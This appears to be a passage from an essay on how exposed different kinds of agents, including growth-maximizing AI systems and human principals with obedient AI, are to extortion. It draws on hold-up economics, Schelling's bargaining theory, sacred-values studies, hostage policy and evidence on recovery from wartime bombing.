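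Baumann's advice about knowledge may not help digital agents much either. Nobody can steal a doctorate, but an AI system that stored its knowledge as software would have it in one of the easiest forms to steal, because a rival could copy the files and use them.

### Printing presses and mines

So far we have assumed that any unit of capital can replace any other. But actual capital can be built for a single purpose, like a turbine made for one dam or a railway that runs to one port. Economists call an asset specific when it is worth much less outside the use or partnership its owner built it for.

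Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain the danger with a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. This just covers the owner's costs, which are $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day for the machine. Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day, and the best offer from another publisher who could use it where it stands is $3,500 a day.

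The first publisher can now claim that the newspaper is doing badly and offer a little over $3,500. The owner will accept, despite losing almost $2,000 a day, because every alternative is worse. Klein and his coauthors call the amount at risk an appropriable quasi-rent, which is the part of an asset's earnings that its user can take without driving the asset into another use. Without the second publisher, the amount at risk would rise to $3,000, which is the $5,500 minus the running costs and the $1,000 that the press could earn elsewhere.

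The press's owner can also threaten the publisher. A newspaper that misses a day can't sell that day's news later, so a threat to remove the press is credible even if removing it would be illegal. Klein and colleagues note that newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not, possibly because a book can be printed later and by a press anywhere in the country. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, Klein (1988) calls this danger "hold-up" and traces it to the investments that firms make for one particular relationship.

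Mining companies have the same problem with governments. While a company is choosing where to dig, it can make countries compete for its investment. Once it has sunk its shafts and laid its railway, it can't take them elsewhere, and the government can raise taxes until the company is barely better off staying than leaving. The economist Raymond Vernon named this the obsolescing bargain in 1971. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first agreement favors the company, but bargaining power shifts to the host government as the company's assets turn into hostages.

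A mine is an especially bad asset to own in a foreign country, because the government can not only damage it but also take it over and sell the ore. The mine therefore has both hostage value and prize value. Williamson pointed out that credible commitments and credible threats both appear mainly where investments are irreversible and specialized. The company's investment makes its promise to stay very believable, but for the same reason it makes any threat to leave hard to believe.

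A growth maximizer that expands as fast as it can will put much of its wealth into power stations, mines and factories. That wealth could go anywhere before it was invested, but afterwards an enemy can find these assets on a map, and they may be as hard to move as a village. The agent may regard its capital as fungible even if one machine can't do another's job.

Defenders of the first view can accept all this and point out that specificity raises the replacement-cost cap on the loss but does not remove it. The owner of the press can lose at most $2,000 a day, or $3,000 if nobody else wants to use it at that site.

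Businesses can also reduce the danger. The publisher and the press owner can merge, sign a long-term contract, or rely on the threat of lost future business to deter cheating. Investors in mines can rely on treaties. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* maintains that governments can no longer easily renegotiate natural resource contracts, because international investment agreements protect the investors. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, also think that an investment treaty can overcome the hold-up problem. They ask why a country would sign away its freedom to change the terms. Their possible answer is that a few poor countries can tip the others from none signing to all signing, which leaves them all worse off.

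These remedies may not work between hostile powers. A treaty is useful only if someone can enforce it, and rivals with no court above them would have to do that themselves. Merging with a publisher protects the press from the publisher, but not from an outsider with a bomb.

A growth maximizer could instead buy only equipment that is easy to move and repurpose. Klein and his coauthors expect people who fear hold-up to do something like this, by making fewer specialized investments or by keeping standby facilities they would not otherwise need. Both cost money. Flexible equipment also tends to be useful to other people, so an owner who buys it to avoid hold-up becomes a more attractive target for thieves. An asset would be safest if its owner could use it anywhere and nobody else could use it at all, but few factories meet both conditions.

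### Growth, capital or paperclips

"Growth maximizer" could describe several different agents, and a threat that influences one may not influence another. In the earlier example, an agent has 50 units, growing at 25% a year, and its enemy can destroy 20 of them. If the agent wants as much capital as possible at some distant date, it should pay up to 20 units to prevent this. An agent that wants the largest possible share of all capital should pay up to 20 to an outsider but no more than 12.5 to its rival.

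An agent that values only its percentage rate of growth loses nothing by its own standard in the attack, because its remaining 30 units still grow at 25%. Nobody can frighten it by threatening to destroy part of its capital. But it also loses nothing by paying a ransom, so an enemy who could slow its growth from 25% to 24% could demand nearly everything it owned, provided that the small remainder kept growing at 25%. Such an agent would probably not last long among competitors, because it would give away its capital for almost no reason. An agent that values the number of units it adds each year is more sensible. The attack cuts its first year's growth from 12.5 units to 7.5, so it has the usual reason to protect its capital.

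Agents that want a final product are different again, because they have more to lose from threats as they get closer to their goal. While a paperclip maximizer still has plenty of capital, it can replace a lost heap of paperclips, so losing a heap that took 10 units of capital to make is a loss of 10 units. But suppose it started with 1,000 units, has turned 900 into paperclips, and an enemy threatens to melt the heap. It could make only a ninth as many paperclips with its remaining 100 units, so it should hand over all 100 to save the heap.

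By this stage the paperclip maximizer is in much the same position as the principal with the town. It doesn't care which paperclips it has, and nobody else wants them, but it no longer has enough capital to replace them and will give up all it has left to keep them. If it had turned the last 100 units into paperclips as well, it would have had nothing to offer an extortionist, like the man with a doctorate and no money. An agent that values capital for its own sake avoids the dangerous stage in between because it has no reason to turn its capital into anything else.

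## The view that willingness to refuse matters more than what is owned

On a third view, exposure to extortion depends mainly on what the target would do when threatened, and much less on what it owns. A threatener who expects a refusal has little reason to make the threat, however much the target loves its town, so a parent who would never pay a kidnapper could be safer than a factory owner who always pays. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they are based on the assumption that a target pays whenever paying costs less than the threatened loss.

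A firm enough policy of refusal protects both the growth maximizer and the principal, but the principal needs a much firmer one. Suppose the enemy always carries out its threat when the target refuses, and that doing so costs it 6. If it demands 12 for the growth maximizer's plant, it loses money on average if the target refuses more than two-thirds of the time. If it demands 1,000 for the principal's town, the principal has to refuse more than 99.4% of the time, because one payment would cover the cost of 166 failed threats.

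### Binding oneself to refuse

An enemy has good reason to doubt an announced refusal, because anyone can make one. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the way to be believed is to give up the freedom to do anything else. In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house bets someone $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet doesn't work if the seller doesn't know about it, or can pay whoever took the bet a small sum to cancel it.

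Similar devices can protect people against threats even when the thing under threat is irreplaceable. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks, and trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. A robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who can't open the vault. A mandatory secret ballot protects voters in the same way, because a voter who can't prove how he voted isn't worth coercing. Schelling even suggested a law, which he admitted might be impractical, that would confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives at once, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom.

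A willingness to refuse has to be in place before the threatener commits to the threat. Schelling points out that it is useless to be "incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger brings a threat that the sender is already committed to. If John Marshal hoped to protect his son by announcing his indifference, he did it too late, because King Stephen already had the boy.

The threatener needs a commitment too. Once the target has refused, a sensible enemy would go home, because it would lose something by burning the town and gain nothing. To make the threat believable, the enemy might stake its reputation on carrying it out, or hire an agent whose salary depends on doing so. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever says them first wins the bargain. But if the two sides bargain by letter, both may commit themselves before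 either letter arrives, and then neither can back down. If this happened in a case of extortion, the town would burn even though neither side wanted it to.

Schelling also recommends bargaining through an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change. A principal that relies on obedient AI systems could order them never to pay a ransom, but they would also obey a later order to pay. To follow Schelling's advice, the principal would have to make them disobedient in this one respect and then convince the enemy that it had done so.

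### Who gets to commit first

Baumann considers these problems in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Paying an extortionist $10,000 may cost the target much more than that, because other people learn that extorting the target works. The target therefore has a reason to refuse even when paying would be cheaper on that one occasion, and this reason grows stronger with the number of potential extortionists.

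Carrying out a threat also affects the threatener's reputation. It makes later threats more believable and, in some circles, such as the mafia, earns respect. But it also warns others that the threatener is a bad partner. Baumann expects the damage to outweigh the benefit in most cases, but he thinks this is far from clear.

Highly intelligent agents may not be able to avoid the contest even if they can predict each other. Baumann imagines two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target would refuse, and so make no threat. But the target might instead foresee that the threatener always carries out its threats, and so give in. Baumann finds both outcomes equally plausible at first sight and sees no obvious solution.

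If only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. An advanced AI might predict a human perfectly while the human can't tell what the AI will do. The human can then make a commitment that the AI can tell is genuine, but the AI can't make one that the human can verify. This is a rare case in which a principal might benefit from being more predictable than its rival. The commitment has to be genuine, because the AI would also predict which parents who vow never to pay will give in within an hour.

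Game theory therefore doesn't settle whether the target or the threatener wins, so the third view has to rely on evidence about who actually refuses. Some of that evidence suggests that people are most stubborn about the things they can't replace.

### Taboo trade-offs

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied what happens when someone puts a price on something people hold sacred. They call a value sacred when a community treats it as infinitely important, so that its members refuse to compare it with money or other ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a child's life against a hospital's budget, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

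*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) describes experiments in which people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage and with "moral cleansing", meaning efforts to reaffirm their own good values. In one experiment, according to the blog Overcoming Bias, 228 people judged a hospital director deciding whether to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. For some participants, the director had to choose between the boy's life and another sacred value, and for the rest, between the boy's life and an ordinary value.

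Hanselmann and Tanner argue in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that treating something as sacred can also make a decision easier, because people who rule out a trade-off in advance don't have to agonize over it. This looks like the kind of commitment Schelling had in mind, and it doesn't require a contract or a bet. A growth maximizer holds nothing sacred, so it would have to commit to refusing in some other way.

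But a sacred value makes a principal more willing to refuse only when it is what the enemy demands. Suppose an enemy threatens to wreck a principal's power stations unless it hands over a holy site. Giving in would trade something sacred for something ordinary, and the principal will probably be too outraged to consider it. Now suppose the enemy threatens to destroy the holy site unless the principal hands over its power stations. This time *refusing* is the taboo trade-off, since it would mean sacrificing the site to keep the power stations, so the same outrage pushes the principal to give in. Most kidnappings for money are like the second case.

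Taboos can also give way. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. A government that won't pay for a hostage's life may find the refusal easier to defend as a choice between this hostage and the people kidnappers would take next. An extortionist can use the same method to get a concession by making the target choose between a holy site and the lives of the people who live around it.

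### Offers that backfired

The best-known field evidence comes from *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. About half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Everyone in the experiments opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about, but only some ruled it out however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists, and it included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and more than 80% of the refugees.

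Each participant responded to one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, which the researchers assigned at random:

- The basic deal required a painful concession. In one version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, which the survey called Judea and Samaria, and there would be two states.
- The second deal added a material benefit. The United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
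- The third deal had no payment, but the other side gave up something sacred of its own. Palestinians would abandon any claim to a right of return, meaning the right of refugees to go back to their former homes in Israel.

The money made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, as an economist would expect, but it increased absolutists' anger and support for violent opposition. A concession by the other side reduced absolutists' hostility. It cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among absolutist students, and the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters among absolutist settlers. These concessions didn't seem to make people more confident that the deal would work, so they were probably not just a better kind of compensation.

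The study tested offers more directly than threats, and an offer to pay is not extortion. One version comes closer because it offered safety from violence in exchange for a concession. Settlers would live free of the threat of war or terrorism if Israel recognized the legitimacy of the refugees' right of return, though Israel would not have to admit any refugees. Absolutists reacted badly to this offer too, but the treaty was hypothetical and their answers did not put them at risk of attack.

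Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) included an actual threat in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They asked 1,418 Iranians to judge a deal in which both Iran and Israel would give up their nuclear energy programs. Some participants read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face more sanctions if it refused. About 14% of the sample thought Iran shouldn't stop its program however great the benefits. For this group, adding money or sanctions lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger they expected it to cause. Everyone else reacted much the same way to every version.

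This is still only modest evidence about threats. The researchers combined the money and sanctions groups because their effects didn't differ significantly, so the result doesn't show what sanctions did alone. The fall in approval was only just statistically significant, even on a one-sided test. In a second experiment, with 579 people, neither money nor sanctions had this effect when the deal concerned nuclear weapons, although a similar share of participants considered those sacred.

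Both studies also involved demands for something sacred, and they suggest that it is hard to bully or bribe people into surrendering it. Neither tested what people would give up to stop an enemy from destroying it, which is the main threat in the first view.

### Governments that won't pay ransoms

Hostage-taking is a fairly close test of this view, because the threat is against someone who can't be replaced and kidnappers usually demand money or prisoners. The United States and Britain say they make no concessions to terrorists, while several other European governments reportedly pay ransoms. If willingness to refuse matters most, we would expect kidnappers to avoid Americans and Britons.

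Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found support for this view. They compared groups of countries that differ in how often they grant concessions, using a statistical model that identifies when the rate of kidnapping changed. From 2001 to 2013, terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

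Brian Michael Jenkins, who began studying hostage-taking for the RAND Corporation in the early 1970s, was much less convinced that refusal deters anyone. His *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) cites a database of terrorist kidnappings between 1970 and 2016. The two countries that refuse concessions most publicly have the most cases, with 356 involving Americans and 149 involving Britons. The database lists 143 cases involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans, although both of their governments have a reputation for paying.

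The two findings conflict less than they seem. Jenkins's figures are raw counts, and Americans may top them simply because so many Americans are abroad and so many groups hate their government. Brandt and his coauthors estimated how many more kidnappings there would have been if the terrorists had got what they wanted. Americans could be the most frequent victims and still be safer than they would be under a government that paid. Jenkins accepts that this is possible. He also thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them prevents it.

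Jenkins gives several reasons why a policy of refusal might not work. Kidnappers may never have heard of it, or may not believe it. They often seize whoever is available and learn the victim's nationality later. Many of them want something the American government can't withhold, such as publicity, a shield against bombing, or money from the victim's family or employer. He concludes that catching kidnappers and destroying their organizations does more to reduce kidnapping than any policy on concessions.

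His point about publicity also applies to agents competing for resources. A firm may save money by refusing to pay a rival, but if the rival benefits when the firm's plant burns down, the rival still has a reason to attack.

Hostages often do worse under a policy of refusal. Jenkins cites a study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, who found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. The think tank New America found that eight in ten of these groups' hostages from the European Union were freed, compared with one in four Americans. Jenkins warns that refusal may be only part of the reason, since these groups were also at war with the United States. Still, while refusal may protect future travelers, it probably leads to the deaths of some current hostages.

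### The cost of proving resolve

Defenders of the first view can use this point to reply to the third. An enemy that doubts a target's resolve will test it, and the test may harm one agent far more than the other.

Suppose an enemy would demand 10 every year for twenty years and attacks each time the target refuses. After three refusals, it accepts that the target will never pay and leaves for good. A growth maximizer would hand over 200 if it always paid, but if it always refused it would lose three ordinary plants at 12 each, or 36 in all. Ignoring interest, refusing is cheaper whenever the maximizer expects at least four demands.

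Now suppose a principal has several towns and values each as much as wealth of 5,000, and the enemy threatens the towns. The principal would lose three towns, equivalent to 15,000, to prove its resolve. Paying for twenty years would cost 200. Even if the enemy raised its price to 50 a year and took the principal's whole fortune of 1,000, the principal would rather pay than lose a single town. If it had only one town, its first refusal would end the threats, because the town would be lost and the enemy would have nothing left to threaten.

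The enemy can also work out that the growth maximizer can bear the losses from refusing three times, so it may never attack, especially since three attacks would cost it 18 and gain it nothing. It knows that the principal can't bear those losses, so it won't believe the principal's announcements that it will refuse. The third view is right that a believable policy of refusal protects its owner, but what an agent owns affects how easily others believe its policy.

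This advantage applies only to the growth maximizer's ordinary plants. It would lose 910, almost everything it has, from a single test against the plant that all its others depend on.

The example also favors the target by assuming that three attacks are enough. In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners, including Senator Robert Kennedy's assassin. Asked about the demand at a press conference, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. According to Jenkins, the terrorists heard the news and murdered two American diplomats and a Belgian official within hours. Refusal has been American policy ever since, yet terrorists have seized Americans hundreds of times. New groups don't necessarily learn from what happened to old ones.

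A reputation for refusing may also not survive a lapse. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting it to help free American hostages in Lebanon. Some hostages were freed, but kidnappers took more people while the deal was going on. The scandal gave later kidnappers a reason to doubt the United States when it said it would refuse. A growth maximizer that has weakened its reputation by paying once can repair it by sacrificing a few more plants, whereas a government has to sacrifice more hostages.

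The principal might try to prove itself with smaller losses by refusing every threat against the ordinary plants it also owns, where it would lose only as much as its rival. But an enemy would learn little from this about what the principal would do for a town, because the plants can be rebuilt. The enemy would learn more if the principal sacrificed something it loved, such as an old bridge or a minor work of art, though the principal would then lose that for good.

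Small steps may help the threatener more. Schelling points out that dividing a threat into a series of smaller ones makes it more believable, because the threatener can carry out the first few as a lesson. An enemy that nobody expects to destroy a whole town might burn one street and then repeat its demand. A growth maximizer that loses one machine at a time can replace each one and keep refusing. The principal would lose a street that it can't replace, and could still save most of the town by giving in.

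## What war damage shows about rebuilding capital and heritage

The replacement-cost cap protects an owner only if the owner can rebuild what an enemy destroys. Twentieth-century bombing provides a way to check this. Bombers flattened some places and left others in the same country almost untouched, so economists could compare the flattened places with the others decades later.

### Japanese cities after the bombing

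During the Second World War, American bombers killed about 300,000 people in 66 Japanese cities and destroyed almost half the buildings and two-thirds of the productive capacity there. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2002) asked whether these cities ever regained their old size relative to the rest of Japan. They used population figures from 1925 to 1965 for 303 cities, about 80% of which suffered little or no damage in the war.

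Davis and Weinstein compared each city's growth between 1940 and 1947 with its growth between 1947 and 1960. Because cities can shrink for many reasons, they used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to isolate the part of the wartime change that came from bombing. The coefficient linking that change to later growth would be 0 if bombing had permanently changed the cities' relative sizes, and −1 if the cities had made up all their losses. The estimate was −1.05. After they accounted for differences in prewar growth, it was −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965, so the typical bombed city needed between 15 and 20 years to regain its relative size.

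Manufacturing recovered along with population. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein 2004), a follow-up covering 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, found that a bombed city typically regained both its share of the country's manufacturing and the particular industries it had before.

Government reconstruction money seems to have played a small part. In Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when these cities grew by 55% to 96%. But Davis and Weinstein counted only spending aimed at particular places. Most food aid, income support and industrial subsidies went to the whole country, so their result doesn't show how much that help sped up Japan's overall recovery.

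Their measure has the same limit throughout. It is each city's *share* of the population, and shares would look the same if the war had cost every city in Japan ten years of growth. Nor did anyone get back what the ruined factories would have made in the meantime. For an agent in a race, those years matter, because a rival growing at 25% a year would multiply its capital 28 times in fifteen years. (Fifteen years is probably a poor guide to how fast machines could rebuild other machines, since it partly reflects how long families take to find housing and move back.)

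In most cities, residents had fled and later returned. Deaths averaged only 1% of the population in the cities that had any. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are a harder test of recovery, because the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's residents and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Both cities still returned to their prewar growth trends, although Hiroshima took a little longer. Davis and Weinstein point out that returning refugees can't explain this, so newcomers and newborn children must have replaced the dead.

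### Vietnamese districts

Unlike Japan, which was already an industrial country when it was bombed, Vietnam was one of the poorest countries in the world. The United States used at least three times as many tons of bombs in the Vietnam War as in the Second World War. Miguel and Roland (2011), in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, used American military records to work out how many bombs, missiles and rockets fell on each of 584 districts. About 70% of them fell on a tenth of the districts.

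A simple comparison could mislead if the Americans had tended to bomb places with poor prospects, so Miguel and Roland used a district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South Vietnam. The heaviest bombing took place near that line, which foreign powers had chosen in 1954 for reasons that had little to do with local economies. They estimated that going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's poverty rate in 1999 by 0.8 percentage points, when the national rate was about 41%. The plausible range ran from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5, so bombing may have had no effect. Heavily bombed provinces seem to have been somewhat poorer in the early 1990s, but their consumption then grew faster and they caught up by 2002. Households in heavily bombed areas were, if anything, more likely to have electricity.

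These figures predate the *Corrigendum to "The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam"*, in which Miguel and Roland acknowledged that they had placed the districts about two degrees of latitude too far north. The correction changed the estimates only modestly.

Outside help was more important in Vietnam than in Japan. Between 1981 and 1985 the more heavily bombed half of the provinces received 31% more state investment per person than the other half, and 50% more in 1985 alone. Miguel and Roland think this probably kept the worst-hit districts out of a poverty trap, in which people are too poor to save and so can never replace what they have lost.

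A growth maximizer could fall into a similar trap. Suppose it has 50 plants that each produce 3 units a year and need 1 unit of upkeep, and it spends 20 units a year running its own computers. That leaves 80 units a year to invest. If an enemy destroys 30 plants, the maximizer still has 20 units a year to rebuild with. If the enemy destroys 40, it has nothing to invest and stays at ten plants forever, unless it can manage with fewer computers. With fewer than ten plants, it shrinks. Such an agent can't use the cap for one plant to decide how much to spend on preventing the whole attack. Vietnam's bombed districts had a government that sent them investment from elsewhere, but an agent surrounded by rivals might have nobody to send it any.

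Miguel and Roland couldn't estimate how much the war cost Vietnam as a whole, because every district shared the loss. They note that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam, $8,666 in Thailand and $16,481 in Malaysia, but they call it speculative to blame the war for the gap. They also found signs of lasting poverty in Quang Tri province, where only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. They warn that countries that recover are more likely to collect good statistics, so studies like theirs may miss the worst cases.

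*Apocalypse Laos* (2021) argues that the legacy of American bombing held back growth and structural change in Laos, which is still among the world's poorest countries. Unexploded bombs remain in the ground in much of the country. A farmer can replace a plough but can't safely use it in a field full of explosives. An enemy can therefore make a threat worse by choosing weapons that leave the site unsafe as well as destroying the equipment.

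### Ball bearings and British food

The growth maximizer's worst exposure in the earlier examples was a single plant that all its others depended on. In 1943, American planners thought they had found a similar weak point in Germany. Almost all military machinery needs ball bearings, and plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's.

Bombers attacked Schweinfurt on August 17, and in September its output was 35% of its pre-raid level. They returned on October 14 and severely damaged the plants again, but 62 of the 228 bombers were lost and the Americans did not attack again for four months. After the war, investigators for the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) inspected German factories and questioned the people who had run them. They found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

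The Germans got around the bearing shortage by drawing on large stocks and redesigning equipment to use other types of bearings. They also gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials and spread production over more sites. Machine tools often survived when the roof fell in on them. By autumn 1944, bearing output had returned to its pre-raid level. Aircraft production held up even better. The Allies hit every known German aircraft plant in early 1944, but the German air force still reportedly accepted 39,807 planes that year, up from 15,596 in 1942.

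The economist Mançur Olson thought planners had misunderstood what makes a good essential. According to a VoxEU column, Olson pointed out that many German machines used ball bearings where plain ones would have done, so the remaining ball bearings could go to the machines that needed them. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) he applied the same reasoning to food. Before the Second World War, Britain imported more than three-quarters of several staples, including wheat, fats and sugar. By 1942 German submarines had helped cut food imports to half their rate in the first months of the war, yet the British ate about as many calories per person as before. Olson concluded that a necessity is a type of use and not a type of good, since some flour keeps people alive and some goes into cakes.

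This weakens the earlier example of a plant that would cost 10 to rebuild and 900 in lost output. If the agent's other plants could run at 80% with a cruder part, it would lose only 180 in output, and the most it should pay to save the plant would fall from 910 to 190.

Substitution works best for an economy with something to spare. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that much of German industry worked only one shift a day and that civilians were living well in the early years of the war. Olson likewise thought that rich countries cope with shortages better because they have more inessential uses to give up. A principal that heats swimming pools and lights football stadiums could switch them off and send the power to its factories. A growth maximizer that already uses every machine and every ton of steel to grow as fast as it can has no luxuries to sacrifice, so it has to take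 the resources from its own expansion. If it foresaw attacks, it would also keep stocks and idle machines, but it would have to give up some growth to do so.

### Oil plants that the bombers kept hitting

Oil was the case where Germany ran out of substitutes. It had little oil of its own, so it had built huge synthetic fuel plants. These plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the Allies began bombing them in May 1944, and 17,000 tons a month by September.

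The Germans rebuilt the oil plants quickly. The Survey describes how several thousand men got Leuna, the largest plant, partly working again about ten days after the first raid. It was back to 75% of capacity in early July, when the bombers hit it again. The Germans put up to 350,000 men to work on repairing and dispersing the oil plants. Over a year of repeated bombing and repair, the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times with more than 6,500 bomber flights, and the plant averaged 9% of its capacity.

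Every part of the Leuna oil plant was replaceable, but the Germans could not hide it or split it up, as they had done with the bearing and aircraft factories. Other industries also depended on it. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because it ran on Leuna's hydrogen. Explosives ran short because oil plants also made most of Germany's nitrogen. In early 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula to stop the Russians, but the tanks had no fuel to move, and the Russians overran them.

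The replacement-cost cap assumes that the enemy attacks once and then leaves the new plant alone. If the enemy will bomb every replacement, the owner has no reason to build one and loses everything the plant would have earned. If replacing a plant costs 10 plus 2 in lost output, and the plant would have earned 25 over the years, the most its owner should pay for lasting safety rises from 12 to 25. A threat of repeated bombing is also much more expensive to carry out, because the enemy has to keep coming back. The Allies could justify thousands of flights to Leuna because they were trying to win a war. For an enemy that only wanted money, the flights might cost more than the ransom.

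### Threatening the recovery itself

By the 1970s, American nuclear planners had weapons that could do as much damage in an afternoon as bombers had done to Leuna in a year, but they still worried that the Soviet Union might recover. Officials in the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169 reviewed the existing policy, which they said concentrated on Soviet nuclear forces and war-supporting industry, and found it inadequate. In January 1974, President Nixon signed a new policy, National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242).

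The Office of the Secretary of Defense set out the details that April in its *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974). If a nuclear war began, the United States would first try to keep it limited by sparing some of the targets that Soviet leaders valued most, holding them "hostage" to give the leaders a reason to negotiate. If that failed, it would "prolong markedly" the Soviet Union's recovery by destroying the economic and military resources needed to rebuild. The aim was for the United States to come out of the war more powerful than its enemy, however badly both were damaged.

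This policy was mainly meant to deter an attack, and the United States wasn't asking for money. But its planners had to choose what to threaten, as an extortionist does. They expected a country to be able to replace its factories, so they threatened what it would use to replace them. For a growth maximizer, this would be the most serious threat possible.

Those targets were hard to identify. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975), officials listed Soviet and Chinese targets critical to each country's "ability to recover at an early time as a major power". They admitted that the number to attack left a lot of room for judgment and that the list would change. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, which examined several studies of such attacks, judged that the problem of national recovery had not been properly formulated for analysis. Olson's criticism of the men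 who chose Schweinfurt may apply here too, since a planner can more easily see which factory makes the most steel than what people would do without it.

The 1975 study also recorded that planners no longer targeted the population as such under the new policy, whereas earlier plans had targeted the urban labor force to some extent. The officials hoped this change would reduce the moral stigma attached to American nuclear doctrine, but they conceded that a great many people would still die because they lived near the targets.

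### Warsaw, Bamiyan and Palmyra

Kyoto, Japan's fifth largest city, escaped the bombing that burned the country's other large cities. According to Davis and Weinstein, American planners feared that destroying such a historic city would strengthen the Japanese will to resist. An enemy who burns a loved city loses the leverage of threatening it and gives its people a new reason to fight, whereas an enemy who burns a warehouse can usually threaten another.

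Warsaw is the best argument against the usual view that nobody can rebuild a place like Kyoto. After the uprising of 1944, German troops demolished the city block by block and destroyed more than 85% of its historic center. Poles rebuilt the Old Town within a few years of the war's end, working from prewar surveys that architects had hidden from the Germans and from Bernardo Bellotto's detailed eighteenth-century paintings of the streets. In 1980 UNESCO added the Old Town to its World Heritage List as an outstanding example of near-total reconstruction.

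So the reconstruction became heritage in its own right. It restored Warsaw's market square and skyline, and people could live there again, but it could not make the new walls the work of medieval masons. Bradford thinks no new thing can acquire that kind of property. Rebuilding also could not restore the old city's life, because the Germans had murdered most of Warsaw's Jews, who were about a third of its inhabitants before the war.

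How much a threatener can demand for an old building depends on which of these things its owners care about. The statue's owner in the earlier example should pay at most 42 to save it, including 30 for its value as that particular statue. A faithful copy on the same spot might keep some of the connection with the past that Matthes describes. If that preserved 20 of the 30, the owner should pay at most 22 to save the original. An owner who cares only about the original stone should still pay up to 42. People may not know how much of the value a copy would preserve for them until they have seen it.

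The two Buddhas of Bamiyan in Afghanistan, the larger about 55 meters tall, are a harder case. Sculptors carved them out of a cliff around the sixth century, and the Taliban blew them up in March 2001. Conservators have collected fragments and shored up the cliff, but experts have argued for more than two decades about whether to rebuild the statues, and the niches are still empty. New Buddhas would contain little of the old stone, and the Buddhist communities that made the originals disappeared from the valley centuries ago. In 2015 a Chinese couple projected an image of the larger statue into its niche for an evening.

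In 2015 the Islamic State group blew up the Temple of Bel and the monumental arch at Palmyra, a ruined ancient city in the Syrian desert. Within months, a team used photographs to have a smaller marble copy of the arch carved by machine in Italy, and in 2016 they put it up in Trafalgar Square in London. The new copy could not replace the original for visitors who had come to Palmyra to see an arch that Romans had walked through.

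In August 2015, Islamic State fighters also killed Khaled al-Asaad, the archaeologist who had looked after Palmyra for some forty years. He had reportedly refused to tell them where its antiquities were hidden. Anyone who tries to restore the ruins will have to work without his knowledge of the site.

### The people who rebuild

Mill thought recovery depended on whether the skilled population survived, and nearly all the recoveries described here met that condition. Most residents of Japan's bombed cities survived and could return home. Vietnamese villagers hid in tunnels and came back to their fields. Up to half a million people in the North worked on repairs, while their children kept studying in small groups with foxholes nearby. Leuna had thousands of repairmen, and Warsaw had architects who remembered the old streets. Even Hiroshima, which lost a fifth of its people at once, could draw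 newcomers from a country where most people had survived. These cases don't show how fast an economy would recover if an enemy killed most of the people who knew how to run it.

AI could change what Mill's condition requires. A growth maximizer's skilled workers might be software, which it could copy and store in many places. To stop it from rebuilding, an attack would have to destroy nearly all the copies, or the machines that run them. A human-centered principal with obedient AI could back up its workers in the same way. In Mill's England, killing a town's people also destroyed the town's ability to recover. After such an attack, the principal's machines could still rebuild every factory, but the people the factories were meant to serve would be dead.

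## Which AI infrastructure could not be replaced quickly

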